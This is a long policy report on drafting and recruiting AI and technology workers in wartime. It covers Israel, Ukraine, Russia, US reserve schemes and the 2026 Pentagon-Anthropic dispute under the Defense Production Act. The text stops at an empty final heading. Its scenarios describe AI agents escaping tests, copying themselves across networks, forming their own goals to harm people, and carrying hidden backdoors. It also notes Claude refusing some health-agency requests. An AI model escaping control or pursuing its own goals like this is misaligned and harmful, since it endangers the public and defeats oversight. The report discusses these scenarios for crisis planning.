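The known penalties depended on what a reservist had done. The army permanently dismissed Michael Majer, an officer in military intelligence, after he wrote online that refusing to fight would help protect Israelis, according to JNS's *IDF dismisses reservists for threatening refusal*. Captain Ron Finer, who was not a technology worker, failed to report for another round after serving more than 270 days. His battalion commander sentenced him to 20 days in prison, the longest term a conscientious objector had received in the war up to that point, according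 to The Times of Israel's *IDF reservist sentenced to 20 days in jail* (2025).

A reservist whom Unit 8200 dismissed as an AI engineer would still have a civilian job and might even welcome returning to it. In that respect, an Israeli reservist can refuse more easily than the law suggests. But dismissals also remove the people most willing to object and show those who remain what happens to objectors. Nobody has publicly identified any signatory of these letters as a builder of the new AI tools, so there is no evidence on whether an engineer could refuse to build one and stay in the unit.

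### Reservation in Ukraine

Ukraine needs soldiers at least as badly as Israel does, and in April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. But it also needs a working economy. It balances the two mainly through "reservation", which allows companies that the government recognises as critical to obtain deferments from mobilisation for some of their staff.

*Criticality and Reservation Status in 2026* (Potomkina and Sintsov, 2026) sets out the rules for Ukrainian technology companies. A company must have no tax debts, pay its employees an average of at least 25,941 hryvnias (about €500) a month, and meet a third condition. One way to meet the third is to belong to Diia City, a special legal regime for technology firms that requires average pay of at least €1,200. A firm outside Diia City can qualify if it does genuine IT work, pays the same average and has at least nine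 employees.

The company then chooses whom to reserve and applies for each person through a government website. It should get an answer within three days. It can normally reserve no more than half of its staff who are liable for service, although the defence minister can raise the limit, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*. Since September 2026 each reserved employee must also earn at least 25,941 hryvnias a month. If a company goes over its quota, its head has ten working days to cancel the excess reservations, or the company may lose its critical status.

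Ukraine's government tightened the rules for reserving staff twice in 2026. In May it raised the pay requirements, which the economy ministry said was meant to stop companies from inflating the number of staff they reserved, according to *Cabinet of Ministers has changed reservation rules*. In October it created a Coordination Centre that must review each proposal to recognise a company as critical. That review alone can take a month, according to Сизов (2026) in *Кабмін суттєво ускладнив бронювання ІТ спеціалістів*. The new rules explicitly mention IT companies but do not guarantee them critical status.

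Companies could not plan far ahead. In November the government was preparing to extend companies' critical status to February 2027 but had not decided whether to extend their employees' reservations, according to УНН's *Бронирование во время мобилизации* (2026). In early December the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said that tens of thousands of businesses could lose their status under revised criteria. Thousands of their workers would then lose their deferments, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Tens of thousands of Ukrainian businesses could lose critical status* (2026).

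### When a deferment depends on an employer

For example, a 30-year-old machine-learning engineer in Kyiv might work for a company that has 40 men liable for service and can reserve 20 of them, including him. If he resigns, his reservation ends and the army can mobilise him. A start-up with eight employees is one person too small to reserve him under the rule for ordinary IT firms. A larger firm can reserve him only if it has critical status and a free place in its quota. If it is still applying for that status, he may have to wait more than a month.

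He faces the same problem if he refuses a task and his manager dismisses him. This gives his manager more power over him than over a colleague who is too old to serve or a woman whom the army cannot mobilise, even if the manager never mentions the army. Employers had the same power over young American scientists whose wartime deferments depended on a letter from them. But the Ukrainian engineer may be worse off, because Ukraine closed its borders to most men aged 18 to 60 in February 2022. It has since let the youngest of them leave, but not men of his age.

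The quota could also affect safety work, because employers must choose whom to reserve. A company that may reserve only half its eligible men has an obvious reason to protect those who bring in revenue, who may not include the people who test products for faults. Some IT workers in Diia City companies complained that employers reserved managers while developers waited for years, according to a headline carried in dev.ua's *Salaries are twice or three times higher than average*. This is only an anecdote, and nobody has measured how reservations affect testing or research. Few Ukrainian software workers do anything resembling frontier safety research.

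The reservation is still a considerable benefit to workers who may otherwise be sent to the front. It also keeps teams together, whereas Israel's repeated call-ups broke them up. A government could keep most of that benefit and weaken the employer's hold over the worker by tying the deferment to the person's skills, or by letting it continue for a few months after the person resigns.

Russia also tied deferment to the employer at first. On 2 March 2022, six days after the full-scale invasion, President Putin signed a decree that let young men at accredited IT companies postpone their compulsory year in the army. They needed a relevant degree and, unless they had recently graduated, at least 11 months' work at accredited companies in the year before the call-up. Their employers submitted their names to the government. When Putin ordered a partial mobilisation of reservists that September,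 the Defence Ministry said it would also exempt certain graduates working in IT, telecommunications, banking and major news organisations.

The 11-month rule penalised gaps as well as resignations. A young programmer who spent two months at a company without accreditation could fail to qualify for deferment at the next call-up, even if he then returned to his old job. Russia did not close its borders to men in general, and many IT workers left. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 were abroad and that four in five of them still worked for Russian companies. Presumably some of them could have had a deferment at home but did not trust it to last. Abroad, they could keep their jobs without depending on their employers to keep them out of the army.

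## American reserves of AI experts: Detachment 201 and the civilian reserve

The United States asks technology workers to volunteer, whereas Israel's army already had a legal claim on many of the programmers it called up in 2023 because it had conscripted them at 18. Some American volunteers have become part-time Army officers in Detachment 201, and the government is also setting up a reserve of AI experts who would remain civilians. After joining, officers have much less freedom than the civilian reservists would.

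### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, four ranks above where officers usually start. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

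The U.S. Army commissioned three more executives on 10 June 2026, according to its *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Dane Knecht is chief technology officer of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. Sam Pullara has the same job at the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures. Serkan Piantino co-founded Facebook's AI research group and was later a vice president at Reddit. Of the seven, only Weil worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind when he joined, and none worked in safety research.

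When a reporter asked a few weeks after the first ceremony which projects the four would work on, an Army official said, "There isn't an answer yet", according to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025). A year later the Army credited them with advice on munitions supply chains, investment in its own arsenals and depots, autonomous systems and defences against drones.

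Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described some of the officers' work in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). They had helped the Army send software developers to work with fighting units, looked for ways to speed up production of critical munitions, and worked on adapting self-driving technology from cars to flying and seagoing robots. Outsiders cannot tell from this account whether the officers' advice was good. The work was mostly about equipping the Army, and none of it was clearly safety work.

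### What a reserve officer owes the Army

The seven are Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists whom the Army assigns individually to active organisations that would need extra people in a war, rather than to a local reserve unit. Defense One reported that the first four would do four weeks of training and then serve one weekend a month. They also have to meet the Army's height and weight standards and pass a fitness test.

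The Army can order such an officer to active duty for up to 15 days a year without the officer's consent. The president can call up reservists of this kind for as long as a year for a named military operation without declaring an emergency. If the president declares a national emergency, the limit is two years. George W. Bush declared one after the attacks of September 2001, and his successors renewed it every year for more than two decades, so the Army could use this two-year power without a new declaration or a vote in Congress. If Congress declares war or an emergency, the Army can keep reservists until six months after it ends.

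A 34-year-old alignment researcher who can't be conscripted under today's draft could therefore be called up if he accepted a commission. He would have one useful argument for staying at his lab, because officials choosing whom to mobilise in a national emergency must by law consider whether a reservist's civilian job is necessary to the nation's health, safety or interest.

Military law applies to reservists while they are training or on active duty. An officer who does not report for active duty commits the offence of absence without leave, and possibly desertion. One who deliberately disobeys a superior's lawful order can go to prison for up to five years in peacetime. Officers must refuse orders that are plainly criminal, but an order to use an unreliable AI model in a command post would probably be lawful, even if the officer thought it reckless. It is also an offence for an officer,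 but not a civilian, to use "contemptuous words" about the president or Congress.

Leaving is also difficult. People who join the armed forces for the first time normally take on an obligation of six to eight years, and the Army can refuse an officer's resignation. During a mobilisation, the president can suspend the rules that let people leave, a power known as stop-loss.

When DefenseScoop asked why the executives could not advise the Army as civilians, Miller replied that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. He also valued their willingness to "get shot at", adding "because they are deployable assets". They are legally deployable, so the Army could send Meta's chief technology officer to a front line without his permission, although it seems very unlikely to do so.

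The Army would also be unlikely to court-martial an executive for turning down an assignment. Israel's Unit 8200 dismissed its 43 protesters, and the US Army would have even more reason to let him leave quietly, since it wants other executives to volunteer. A junior engineer who joined on the same terms would have less protection, because few people would notice the case. If the Army extends the model from executives to ordinary researchers, the legal penalties will matter more.

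### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Some of the new officers have a financial stake in companies that sell to the military. After the first four joined, nearly two dozen people, including officials and defence analysts, spoke anonymously to the news site Military.com. Some officials in the Pentagon and Congress were excited that the executives might speed up innovation, but the sources also worried about the ethical boundary between the executives' military and corporate jobs.

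The Army replies that the executives may not work on any matter that affects their own financial interests. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, an Army spokesman, told DefenseScoop that they also file confidential financial disclosures, take ethics training every year, and get a legal review of each task. The law bars them from choosing vendors.

These serious controls address the most blatant danger, an executive steering a contract to his own company, but they work less well for general advice. An officer who persuades generals that they need more autonomous drones may help a whole industry, including companies he knows well, long before anyone chooses a vendor. Army lawyers have to decide when such advice becomes a conflict of interest, and the public cannot check their decisions because the disclosures are confidential.

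The controls also limit how the Army can use its recruits' expertise. Miller said that Sankar could not deal with the Army's AI programmes in his reserve role and had helped with managing talent instead. This is the right rule for Sankar, because Palantir sells AI to the military, but it prevents the Army from using the company's technology chief on AI programmes. The problem is worse in safety work, because the people who best understand a failing model usually work for the company that built it.

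### The National Defense Executive Reserve

The government has tried a civilian version of this before. In 1955 Congress amended the DPA to let the president train business executives to fill government posts in a national defence emergency. President Eisenhower set up the National Defense Executive Reserve the following year. Its members stayed in their civilian careers, trained periodically, and expected to help run the economy if war came.

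President Obama restated the rules in a 2012 executive order. It lets any agency form a unit of recognised experts from outside the full-time federal workforce. The head of the agency can activate the unit only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds in writing that an emergency affecting national defence exists and that the agency needs the unit. The order sets no penalty for members who do not report for duty.

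An agency could have used this order to recruit AI evaluators, but the scheme suited older kinds of expertise that go out of date more slowly. The executives who joined in the 1960s were preparing for nuclear war, and the programme dwindled after the Cold War. A railway manager's knowledge might have stayed useful for a decade. An evaluator who leaves a frontier lab can be out of date within months, so an AI reserve would have to keep recruiting people who still work on the newest models, whom their employers can least spare.

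### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new civilian reserve in NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI and national security. Section 5(b) calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve "of non-governmental AI talent" to support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, leads the project with the Department of Homeland Security.

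The one-sentence section does not specify how many people the reserve needs, who can activate it, what members will earn or whether they can decline. OPM had 120 days, until 3 October, but only had to "initiate efforts", which it could do without enrolling anyone. Trump did not provide any money either.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include responses to accidental malfunctions, where safety researchers would be most useful, as well as attacks. The term appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may belong with the classified annex that Trump ordered.

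On 1 December 2026 OPM accidentally published a draft recruitment website with more details about the civilian reserve, and soon took it down. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and Wolfram (2026) summarised its report in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*. Volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. Much like AI evaluators, they would tell officials when to rely on an advanced model, when to expect mistakes from it, and how those mistakes could affect essential services.

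Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. This requirement rules out most staff at frontier labs if applicants must already hold a clearance. It rules out only foreign staff, still a large group, if OPM will sponsor new clearances.

Members would probably become special government employees, a status for people who work for the government at most 130 days a year. Elon Musk held this status while running the cost-cutting effort DOGE. It has looser conflict-of-interest rules than a permanent job and lets a private employer keep paying the person's salary. That could matter because Wolfram calls the roles unpaid, although he quotes nothing from the site about pay.

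Volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their employers, and OPM was still working with ethics officials on the other conflict rules. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of such arrangements, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." An OPM spokesperson confirmed that staff had published the draft in error, so these terms may change.

The reserve might not survive a change of president because it has neither its own funding nor a basis in statute, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* The group, which lobbies for AI regulation, wants Congress to use the annual defence bill to charter a reserve of experts with security clearances. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, disagrees with the group about much else in AI policy but also wants a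 reserve. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a part-time one attached to the US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists for a year or two.

### The surge-capacity report

The most detailed plan is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). The grid, stolen-weights and false-alarm scenarios described earlier come from this report.

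The report first explains why the government should not hire these people permanently. Hundreds of specialists at anything like market pay would cost too much, and the law caps federal salaries at six figures, while top frontier researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year. Permanent staff would also lose touch with the newest models, and the government cannot predict which specialists it will need.

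Four of the report's seven crises have not come up yet:

- A company releases a model that can piece together secret gaps in American satellite coverage from public sources.
- An American spy agency's hacking agent breaks out of a test, copies itself onto the open internet and tries to acquire more computing power.
- Someone gets round a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to design a pathogen, which they then release.
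- A drug company's AI agent develops goals of its own, designs a toxic compound and looks for people online who will put it in a reservoir.

The report sorts experts into eight types and lists the types that each of seven crises would require. The last column of the table shows how many of the crises would require each type.

| Type of expert | Typical work in a crisis | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing what the model can do and finding its weaknesses | 7 |
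| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why the model behaves as it does and how to control it | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | Stopping models from colluding or setting each other off | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitoring computing use, rolling back or shutting down systems | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Removing backdoors, protecting weights | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated or secret data | 4 |
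| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security controls against standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Blocking jailbreaks and malicious prompts | 0 |

Almost every crisis calls for evaluators and safety engineers, who make up much of a frontier lab's safety team. The report's zero is odd because one of the crises begins with a jailbreak. It probably reflects how the report sorted people, since the same job is given to other specialists.

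LawAI does not say how likely each of its seven scenarios is, and its team picked crises in which government-coordinated experts could make a substantial difference. The scenarios therefore show what such experts might do, but not how many real AI emergencies would need them. Some emergencies might be ordinary cyber attacks that existing security staff can handle.

The case against existing hiring powers is firmer because it rests on rules anyone can check. Agencies can borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with their employers, but the act excludes for-profit companies, where most of the experts work. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but may not give them work that regular employees already do. Schedule A lets agencies hire without the usual competition and assign a wider range of work, but it provides no way to share the cost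 with an employer. Hiring through any of these three routes usually takes months.

Security clearances add more delay, and past drug use can disqualify people or deter them from applying. According to the report, this is a particular problem in Silicon Valley. Stock ownership is another obstacle, because a researcher who owns shares in a lab has a financial interest in many decisions about AI. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of government work. Agencies may also compete for the same experts during a crisis.

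The US Tech Force gives some idea of how fast the government can hire. OPM wanted the first full group of 1,000 in place by September 2026 (LawAI, *US Tech Force*). By mid-November, agencies had hired about 500 engineers (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). That is well short of the plan but about twice as many as the previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in over a year. Some of the delay comes from habit. Officials have cleared political appointees in days or weeks when someone senior insisted, and agencies can grant interim clearances so that people start work while the investigation continues.

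The report's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would choose members, clear them and appoint them as special government employees before any crisis, because these steps are slow. Members would stay in their ordinary jobs until needed, but they would train together regularly and receive reservist-style pay and job protection. The report considers the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as possible homes for the corps.

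It also recommends cheaper steps, such as an inventory of the experts agencies already employ and contracts that keep outside specialists on call. Only the corps might be enough on its own, according to the paper.

OPM's draft resembles this plan but seems to lack two of its main attractions, the pay and the job protection. A federal law on military service requires labs to give Army reservists their jobs back after active duty, but it does not cover civilian AI experts. Congress could extend the law to them, as it did in 2022 for FEMA's part-time reservists.

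### Sixty days in a model incident

Suppose an American alignment researcher at a lab in San Francisco has joined the civilian reserve. A rival lab's agent escapes from a test and starts copying itself across government networks, and officials ask her to come to Washington for 60 days to help find the copies.

Officials at the agency that takes her on, presumably the Defense Department if OPM keeps to its draft, would assign her work. They could ask her to design a test that recognises the agent by its behaviour, which would be safety work, or to adapt the agent for use against another country. Nothing OPM has published would limit her work to the emergency that brought her in.

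If the role is unpaid, either her lab continues her salary or she gives up about a sixth of a year's income. Many frontier researchers could afford that, but a graduate student or someone at a small nonprofit might not. If the lab pays, it will be paying her to investigate a competitor. Her shares may also rise if she concludes that the rival was careless. Federal law makes it a crime for officials, paid or unpaid, to take part in a matter that affects their own or their employer's financial interests, unless the government grants a waiver. Ethics lawyers would have to settle this before she could start, ideally months before.

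Her conflict of interest would be much greater if the agent had come from her own lab. She might know better than anyone outside the company how to find it, but OPM's draft would bar her from advising on it. She could still help as an employee, but the lab's lawyers would decide what she told the government. Under a strict conflict rule, reservists would therefore work on the incidents they know least about. A sensible compromise would let her explain how the model works while someone else judges whether her employer was at fault.

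As a civilian volunteer, she could probably decline to go, and once in Washington she could refuse a task and resign. The lab could also refuse to release her, and without job protection she might have to choose between the reserve and her career. A manager could keep her from going just by mentioning that the next model was launching in six weeks.

If she had instead joined the Army Reserve, her commander would assign the work and the Army would pay her. The lab could not lawfully fire her for going, but she could not refuse to go, and the Army could use its longer call-up powers to keep her beyond the 60 days. The civilian reserve as drafted would let her refuse but would not protect her job if she went.

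Her lab would lose one evaluator for two months, which most teams could absorb. A larger call-up would be harder to absorb. If the government took 20 of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count for 60 days, it would remove about 5 per cent of them, or slightly less than 1 per cent of their combined work for the year. That is a small loss in exchange for containing a runaway agent.

But the losses would be uneven. The table suggests that officials would ask mostly for evaluators and safety engineers, in the same weeks that every lab should be checking whether its own agents could escape in the same way. A team of eight that lost three people would have to delay its next release or test it less, while competitors that had lent nobody would not.

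The lab might benefit when she returned, because she would have seen a serious failure from the inside. But if the government had classified the details, she could not tell her colleagues what to look for. Officials could reduce this loss by giving a few people at each lab security clearance to receive such findings, or by declassifying the technical lessons quickly.

### Would a reserve strengthen safety work?

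A civilian reserve on the terms set out in the surge-capacity report would probably give officials independent advice about AI failures. Today an official who wants to know why a model has failed often has to ask the company that sold it. CAISI could give a second opinion, but its team was small when the report appeared. A few dozen evaluators who already knew the officials and had practised with them would make it harder for a vendor to play down a fault or for a frightened general to exaggerate one.

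The labs' losses are manageable if the government also draws on experts from elsewhere. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE have more staff with clearances, and the report describes them as the easiest source of help. Safety nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research are small, but their staff are more likely to be US citizens and less likely to own shares in a lab. Limiting how many people officials could take from one team at once would protect the labs' own testing.

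Detachment 201 is the only one of these American AI schemes that has operated for a year, and its record is a reason for caution. The Army recruited able technologists and, reasonably, assigned them to the Army's problems. Members of a reserve that advises the Defense Department would face similar pressure to work on the department's problems, and an evaluator who spent her call-up speeding up drone purchases would have added nothing to safety. Congress or OPM could guard against this by stating the purpose of a call-up in the order that activates it.

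A reserve also cannot replace permanent staff. The government has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs, and more than 1,000 people have left its main cyber security agency. Wolfram reports that Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid". Someone inside an agency has to notice that a model is misbehaving, know whom to call, and understand the answer. Using volunteers as an excuse to cut those staff would make the government less safe.

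A military commission would add little for this kind of work. It would guarantee that the researcher turned up, which matters if an emergency is so dangerous or unpopular that volunteers stay away. But evaluation is hard to supervise, because a commander usually cannot tell whether an evaluator has looked properly for a backdoor or stopped at the first reassuring result. The Army would be relying on the researcher's judgement and candour, which it cannot secure by threatening a court-martial.

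## The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused his terms. He never issued the order. Instead he declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and the two sides were still in court over that decision in November.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

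American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

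At first the Pentagon did not treat the two limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

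Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave technical reasons as well as moral ones. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

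Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

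### How the Defense Production Act compels a company

Hegseth was probably threatening to use powers in Title I of the DPA, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote it the day after the ultimatum.

The simplest power lets an official give an order priority by marking it "rated", which means the company must fill it before its ordinary orders. If Anthropic ran short of computing capacity, it would have to serve the Pentagon's requests before a bank's. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute challenged it.

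The president can also make a company accept an unwanted order if he finds the company capable of doing the work. Under the regulations, the company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the order's rating. It may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override a rejection on either ground.

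The broadest power is allocation, which lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. Officials used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but have otherwise rarely used the power. The regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders would not secure enough supply or would badly disrupt it. Those criteria fit poorly with a dispute about contract terms, since the Pentagon already had Claude.

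Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for Anthropic, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If a company delays customers' orders in order to obey, those customers cannot claim damages for the delay. Rozenshtein thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days.

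Congress had extended the Act only to the end of September 2026. On 8 October officials still promised refineries up to $150 million under Title III, which funds production, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Two weeks later President Trump invoked the Act again to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Congress therefore appears to have renewed at least part of the Act, but neither announcement explains how. Because both concern spending, they do not establish whether Congress also renewed the Title I powers of compulsion unchanged, though the two titles have usually expired on the same date.

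### Claude without limits, or a retrained Claude

Rozenshtein separates two demands the Pentagon might have made. In the milder one, Anthropic would hand over the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that the product was unchanged, because its weights and capabilities would be identical, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions of supply. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its service, that it never sells Claude without them, and that the government was therefore ordering a new product.

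Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act's use on AI, considered neither argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the language on allocation is so broad. It also helps the government that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems.

The Pentagon could instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions it had learned. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order goods a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, but courts have recently been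 sceptical when officials find vast powers in ambiguous laws.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the DPA plainly allows some compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether training a model expresses a company's views. If it does, the First Amendment might protect Anthropic from having to train Claude to act on values the company rejects.

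The two demands would affect safety work differently. Dropping the contractual limits would leave Claude's safety training in place, but the military could use the model where Anthropic's own tests suggested it was unreliable. Retraining would require alignment researchers to remove behaviour they had built and to check whether removing one refusal had weakened others, probably by a deadline the military set.

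No court has decided whether the DPA allows either demand. Hegseth never issued an order, so Anthropic had none to challenge.

### Could the engineers resign?

An order under the Defense Production Act would bind Anthropic, but nothing in the Act lets an official assign a particular engineer to the work. President Obama's 2012 executive order on using the Act requires the Labor Secretary to plan for the workers that defence production needs, but does not authorise the secretary to assign them.

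Suppose Anthropic had accepted an order to retrain Claude and asked an alignment researcher to prepare the training data. She could decline, but the company could then dismiss her, and it would have more reason than usual to do so because its executives might face prosecution if the work wasn't done. She could also resign. The Act sets no penalty for quitting, and the Thirteenth Amendment would make such a penalty hard to defend. But if she moved to a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, she might get the same request there.

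If an engineer and her whole team resigned, Anthropic would have to tell the Pentagon that delivery would be late and explain why. A company that cannot do the work has not wilfully disobeyed the order. Prosecutors might consider the failure wilful, though, if executives had encouraged the resignations to defeat the order. The penalties apply to any "person", which includes individuals, so an executive who refused on the company's behalf would run a greater legal risk than an engineer who resigned.

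A government lawyer would have only a weak argument that the Act lets the president compel the engineer directly. The Act excludes employment contracts in its clause on priority and forced acceptance, while its separate allocation clause covers "services" without mentioning employment. The lawyer could read the second clause aggressively, as allowing the president to allocate the services of particular people. But Congress passed the Act only five years after the Senate had rejected civilian labour conscription during a world war, and it is hard to believe that Congress then authorised such conscription through the word "services" alone.

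No court has ruled on that argument, or on whether an employee who refuses a task under a DPA order could be personally guilty of disobeying it. Rozenshtein's analysis covers only what the government can demand of the company.

### The designation and the two courts

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation later that day.

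The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The law before Judge Lin in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges to the other, a 2018 law, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. That law concerns the risk that "any person" might sabotage or subvert such a system or "otherwise manipulate" the technology, a definition that fits an American company much more easily.

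Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also counted the DPA threat against the government, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential days before calling it a danger to national security. In April, officials were discussing with the company how to use its new Mythos model.

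The Washington court had refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

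On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk in Claude. He rejected the First Amendment claim because he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin had concluded from much the same events that officials would have tolerated the refusal if Anthropic had kept quiet about it.

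Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

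The full court will probably take the case, according to the latest assessment, from 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until it acts, the September ruling stands.

### The government's reasons

The Pentagon's case is stronger than Hegseth's posts about "defective altruism" suggest. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can remove Amodei. If each supplier set its own conditions, a commander would have to know which missions each one allowed. Hegseth had demanded access only for lawful purposes, so on this view Anthropic was asking for a contractual right to enforce rules that the government already had to follow.

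Officials also had practical worries. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Nobody would want to have to make that call while missiles were in flight. During a military operation overseas, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. As the D.C. Circuit stressed, Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to follow principles that Anthropic chooses, so a customer cannot learn from the contract everything the model will refuse.

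Anthropic had answers to some of this. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The company fixed the health agency's problem. Once it delivers a model to the military, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. But testing does not remove the need to trust the developer. Safety researchers worry that a model can have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and the Pentagon is entitled to share that worry.

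These reasons easily justify buying another company's model. Lin agreed the Pentagon could do that, and Amodei had offered to help. They are much weaker grounds for telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. They also provide little support for a DPA order, because an official who fears that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude should not want the company's unwilling staff to retrain it.

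### How employees at other labs responded

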